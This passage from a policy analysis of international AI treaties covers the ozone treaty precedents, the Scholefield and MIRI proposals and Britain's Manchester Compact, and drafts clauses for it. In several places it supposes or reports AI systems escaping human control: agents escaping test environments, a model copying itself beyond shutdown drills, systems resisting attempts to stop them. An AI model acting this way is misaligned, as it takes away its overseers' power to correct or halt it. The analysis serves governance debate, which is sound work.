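Triggers also give whoever does the measuring a reason to look less closely, or to drop a threshold after passing it, as xAI did. A treaty with a trigger therefore has to name who decides whether the triggering event has occurred, and that shouldn't be the party that would have to stop.

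### What the ozone treaties got right

The ozone negotiators planned from the start to follow general language with exact limits. In March 1985 governments couldn't agree on limits for CFCs, so the Vienna Convention mostly committed them to cooperate on research and monitoring. It also allowed for protocols, which are separate treaties with detailed rules, open only to members of the convention. The conference that adopted the convention also passed a resolution to hold another conference on a CFC protocol, in 1987 if possible. The AI summits have never set a date like this for a more exact agreement between governments.

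The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 met that target. Industrialised members had to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs and then halve it by 1999, while developing countries with low consumption had ten more years. To enter into force, the protocol needed ratification by at least eleven countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's estimated consumption in 1986. Without the consumption requirement, eleven minor users could have started a treaty that made little difference. The protocol also dealt with free riders by requiring members to ban CFC imports from countries that stayed outside.

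The protocol's rules on changes may be the most useful part for AI. Members can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers by a vote that binds every member, without new ratifications. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that accept it. Members of an AI treaty could similarly vote to change a computing threshold as the technology advanced, and ratify only new kinds of duty. The Council of Europe's convention has no such procedure, since an amendment takes effect only after every party accepts it.

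The politics of ozone are much harder to copy. The United States wanted limits on CFCs, and industry could develop substitutes. The US government now argues against international rules on AI, and nobody has a safe substitute that does everything a frontier model does.

The United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway had banned CFCs in most spray cans by the early 1980s, before any international limits existed, and then pressed other countries to follow. Their national laws didn't hinder a later treaty, which weakens the British government's case for delaying its own AI bill until there are common principles.

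### Two treaties proposed in 2025

Scholefield and colleagues and MIRI have both proposed AI treaties with exact conditions, but they put the burden of proof on opposite sides.

| | Conditional AI safety treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Agreement against superintelligence (MIRI) |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Developers may train large models under oversight | Nobody may train models above a fixed limit |
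| Condition | Auditors can pause development if they find the risks unacceptable | The limit stays until development can proceed safely |
| Verification | Audits of models, information security and company governance | Tracking of AI chips and monitoring of how owners use them |
| Who leads | A network of AI safety institutes | The United States and China |
| Role of middle powers | Their institutes help to audit | They control parts of the chip supply chain and accept monitoring |

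Scholefield and colleagues' proposal would give middle powers more influence. The existing network of institutes could grow into the one they describe, but its members would need the legal power to make American and Chinese developers pause. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has shown any wish to grant that power.

MIRI's plan requires the two great powers to take part from the beginning, while other countries would mostly just join. It would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a hundredth of the threshold in South Korea's law, so it would stop frontier training on the day it took effect. Owners of more than about sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Inspectors can find a large cluster of chips more easily than they can judge a model's intentions, so the plan is probably simpler to verify than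 a safety audit. It also requires much more of governments, and MIRI accepts that the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

The choice between the two depends largely on how good the audits are. If auditors can recognise a dangerous model before it does harm, the audit treaty gives up far less of AI's benefit. If they can't, the treaty would let training continue up to the point of failure, as in the third row of the two-government example.

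### Preparing terms for a crisis

Neither treaty has much chance while Washington opposes it. Chatham House (2026), the British foreign policy institute, argued in March that a crisis could create a narrow opening for agreement and that governments should prepare for it now. Its report examines Chernobyl, the 2008 financial crisis and the WannaCry cyberattack. It recommends diplomatic back-channels and networks of experts, comparable to the Cold War "red phones", and better ways for companies to share information with governments, since companies hold most of the data on what their models can do and how they fail.

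Chernobyl supports the case for preparation. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted two conventions, one on notifying other countries of a nuclear accident and one on helping them respond. They moved this fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in the two years before. The guidelines were vague and had failed to make the Soviet Union report the accident promptly, but negotiators could use them as a basis for binding law.

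The response to the financial crisis followed a similar course. In April 2009 the G20 leaders turned an existing forum of regulators into the Financial Stability Board and gave it a wider role. But a shock doesn't guarantee agreement. The WannaCry attack spread around the world in May 2017 and disabled hospital computers in England, yet a UN group of experts on rules for cyberspace ended its talks without agreement the next month.

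The obvious objection is that by the time a crisis comes, it may be too late to act. Chernobyl contaminated a large area, but engineers could still contain the reactor. If an AI system escaped human control and resisted attempts to stop it, a treaty ready to sign the next morning might be no use. Preparation helps much more with misuse, such as a cyberattack, where governments would probably still be able to act.

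Governments also tend to agree first on the measures that require the least of them. The two conventions that followed Chernobyl covered warnings and assistance, and a convention on reactor safety came only in 1994. After an AI scare, governments might likewise set up a hotline within months but leave training unregulated for years.

Governments could reduce the problem of timing by using near misses as the trigger, such as the AI agents' escapes from test environments in 2026, instead of waiting for a catastrophe that kills people. A treaty could require an emergency meeting after the next near miss to consider a draft text prepared in advance. The members would still have to agree at that meeting.

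### What Britain proposed

Burnham's proposal came after smaller shocks of this kind. According to Byrne's transcript, he told MPs on 30 November 2026 that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks that month than in the previous six months combined. One suspected case was an attack on the government department that pays pensions and benefits.

The UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out the proposed "Manchester Compact", which Britain wants the G20 to agree during its presidency in 2027. Its core principle is that people must always keep control of AI, and it has four elements:

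- **Control:** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- **Transparency:** Developers tell governments and the public about the risks they know of, and report incidents quickly.
- **Independent checks:** Outside experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
- **AI for good:** Developers build AI for purposes such as science and medicine, and keep it away from people who would misuse it.

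Two dates make the plan more definite than most summit diplomacy. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. G20 leaders will then meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026).

The Compact isn't currently a conditional commitment, because it has no entry threshold or trigger. Burnham called its four principles the "start of a conversation". It looks more like the framework stage of the ozone sequence. The institute's standards could become the protocol, though it is unclear whether they will be exact enough.

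### What the four principles leave open

The most serious omission from the four principles is a duty to stop. They require that people be able to intervene when a model goes wrong, but they don't require anyone to do so, or to hold back a model whose risks the experts consider too high. They also don't define an unacceptable risk. Less than two weeks earlier, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had identified the same two gaps in British law, as well as gaps in controls on companies' internal use of models and in protection for whistleblowers. Byrne, who chairs the committee, welcomed the principles as an echo of its report, but they fall short of it on these points.

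Each principle could become an explicit commitment with a little more detail. The illustrative clauses below would each begin "Every signatory will require that" and would apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

| Element | What it leaves open | Wording that outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Who has to be able to intervene, and how | "developers show an outside examiner every three months that staff can shut down every copy they run within one hour" |
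| Transparency | Which incidents count, and how quickly companies must report them | "developers report within 72 hours any case in which a model enters an outside system without permission" |
| Independent checks | Who chooses the experts, and what they may see | "experts whom the developer neither chooses nor pays examine each model for 30 days before release, and publish their conclusions" |
| AI for good | Which uses are harmful, and whether anyone may download the model | "developers do not publish a model's weights until those experts have tested whether it helps to make biological or chemical weapons" |

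Anyone who downloads a model's weights, or parameters, can run it without the developer's help.

#### Control

The control clause deliberately commits governments to less than the principle does. If current safety methods have serious limitations, no government can honestly promise that AI will do what people want, but it can promise that developers will practise shutting models down. The clause covers only part of the danger, because passing such a drill wouldn't prove that staff could stop a model that had copied itself elsewhere. It would also need a consequence for failure, such as barring the developer from using the model to build its successor until the developer passes.

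#### Transparency

The British government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require organisations that run essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. "Quick" reporting of AI incidents could also mean within 24 hours, or it could mean within seven days, as in South Korea's draft rules.

Transparency rules also have to specify what companies may withhold. At the hearing, Byrne pointed out that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's recent report on the company. Some of the redactions may have been justified, since details of how a company speeds up its research could help its competitors do the same. The Compact could let companies redact such details in public as long as an independent reviewer sees the full version and states whether the redactions change the conclusions.

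#### Independent checks

Burnham went further in person than his office did in writing, suggesting that experts might be "potentially embedded" in AI companies. Embedded experts would see models before release, when dangerous capabilities first appear. They would also see trade secrets, which would raise the same inspection problem that has blocked many arms agreements. Companies may accept British experts more readily than experts from a G20 partner such as China, and China may not accept checks that only Britain and the United States carry out.

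#### AI for good

The fourth principle is the vaguest and could cause the most trouble. Burnham told MPs that developers should keep their models in the hands of good actors. Taken literally, this would rule out publishing the weights of a powerful model, since nobody can control who downloads them or recall them afterwards. The MPs' committee wants stronger safeguards for such releases. But Chinese companies publish many of the best downloadable models, and Beijing could easily read a ban as an attack on its industry. A test for weapons risk before release would treat American and Chinese developers alike and leave most models free to download.

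### How other governments have responded

American support for the Compact looked unlikely even before Britain announced it. In September, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that Washington would press G20 members not to create new institutions for AI. Later that month, Trump called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted this even with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

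There is some room for a deal. Washington's main objection in September was to new bodies, and the Compact may not need one, because national institutes could apply common standards in their own countries. Washington's position could also change. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) reported that the administration wanted the world to follow its lead while its own advisers disagreed about AI policy. Burnham tried to make agreement easier by calling his principles a step towards "global guardrails" and crediting the word "guardrails" to Trump. This is another use of constructive ambiguity, which might get an American signature without any agreement on what a guardrail is.

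China's view is harder to establish. Its embassy would not confirm whether China would attend the G20's September meeting on AI. Beijing has been more willing than Washington to support international rules, but it has also proposed its own organisation to develop them. It may therefore support the Compact's content but prefer a different forum. Neither Beijing nor Washington appears to have endorsed the Compact as of early December.

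Canada had already signalled that it would argue at the G20 for balancing innovation with safety and public trust. More than 20 countries, including Germany and Ireland, are behind the Finnish and Norwegian appeal and want much the same as Burnham. The two efforts overlap and could compete for the same ministers' attention, but their members could also form the core of a stricter agreement.

Britain itself is divided. Breese found in October that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. The Greek news site Enikos (2026), summarising an analysis by Politico, also described splits in London and a very tight timetable. Some of the Compact's vagueness may therefore be ordinary indecision rather than deliberate ambiguity. The institute's standards should help show which it is, because a government that has made up its mind can put numbers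 in them.

### A conditional version of the Compact

In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, a Chatham House commentary, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can lead on guardrails against loss of control but needs the United States and China to join. Any limit on training clearly needs both countries. But if the whole Compact takes effect only once both join, either of them can block it.

The G20 can't solve this by itself. It has no power to compel anyone, and its leaders normally agree texts by consensus. They can proceed without Washington, as they did in November 2025, when the United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit and the other leaders issued a declaration over its objections. Stan thinks that G20 language still matters because governments cite it when they act at home. But a declaration without the United States would not bind American developers.

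Britain could instead attach different conditions to different duties, depending on how much each is worth to a country that acts alone.

| Duty | When it would start | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious AI incidents | On signature | Useful at home even if nobody else joins |
| Require outside testing before a model goes on sale | When members make up a set share of the world market for AI | Developers are less likely to abandon a large joint market |
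| Halt the use of AI to build its successors if control drills fail | When the United States and China have both accepted | Worth little unless it binds the countries with the developers |

The first duty needs no entry threshold, because it benefits the country that adopts it. The second resembles the eight-state example, in which a state loses by joining alone but gains once enough others join. The third gives the great powers a veto, but only over the part of the Compact that can't work without them.

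Middle powers could write the second condition into their own laws. The British Parliament, for example, could pass a testing requirement that takes effect once countries with a given share of the market have passed similar ones. American states have used this method in an agreement on presidential elections, which takes effect only when its members hold a majority of the electoral votes. Such a law would address the British government's worry about acting first and let other governments see exactly what Britain had promised.

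Conditions can become excuses, especially when a government chooses one it expects never to be met. A deadline would limit this. For example, if the market share were still too small by the end of 2028, the compact could require its members to vote publicly on whether to start without the missing countries. Governments that had signed only for appearances would then have to vote no.
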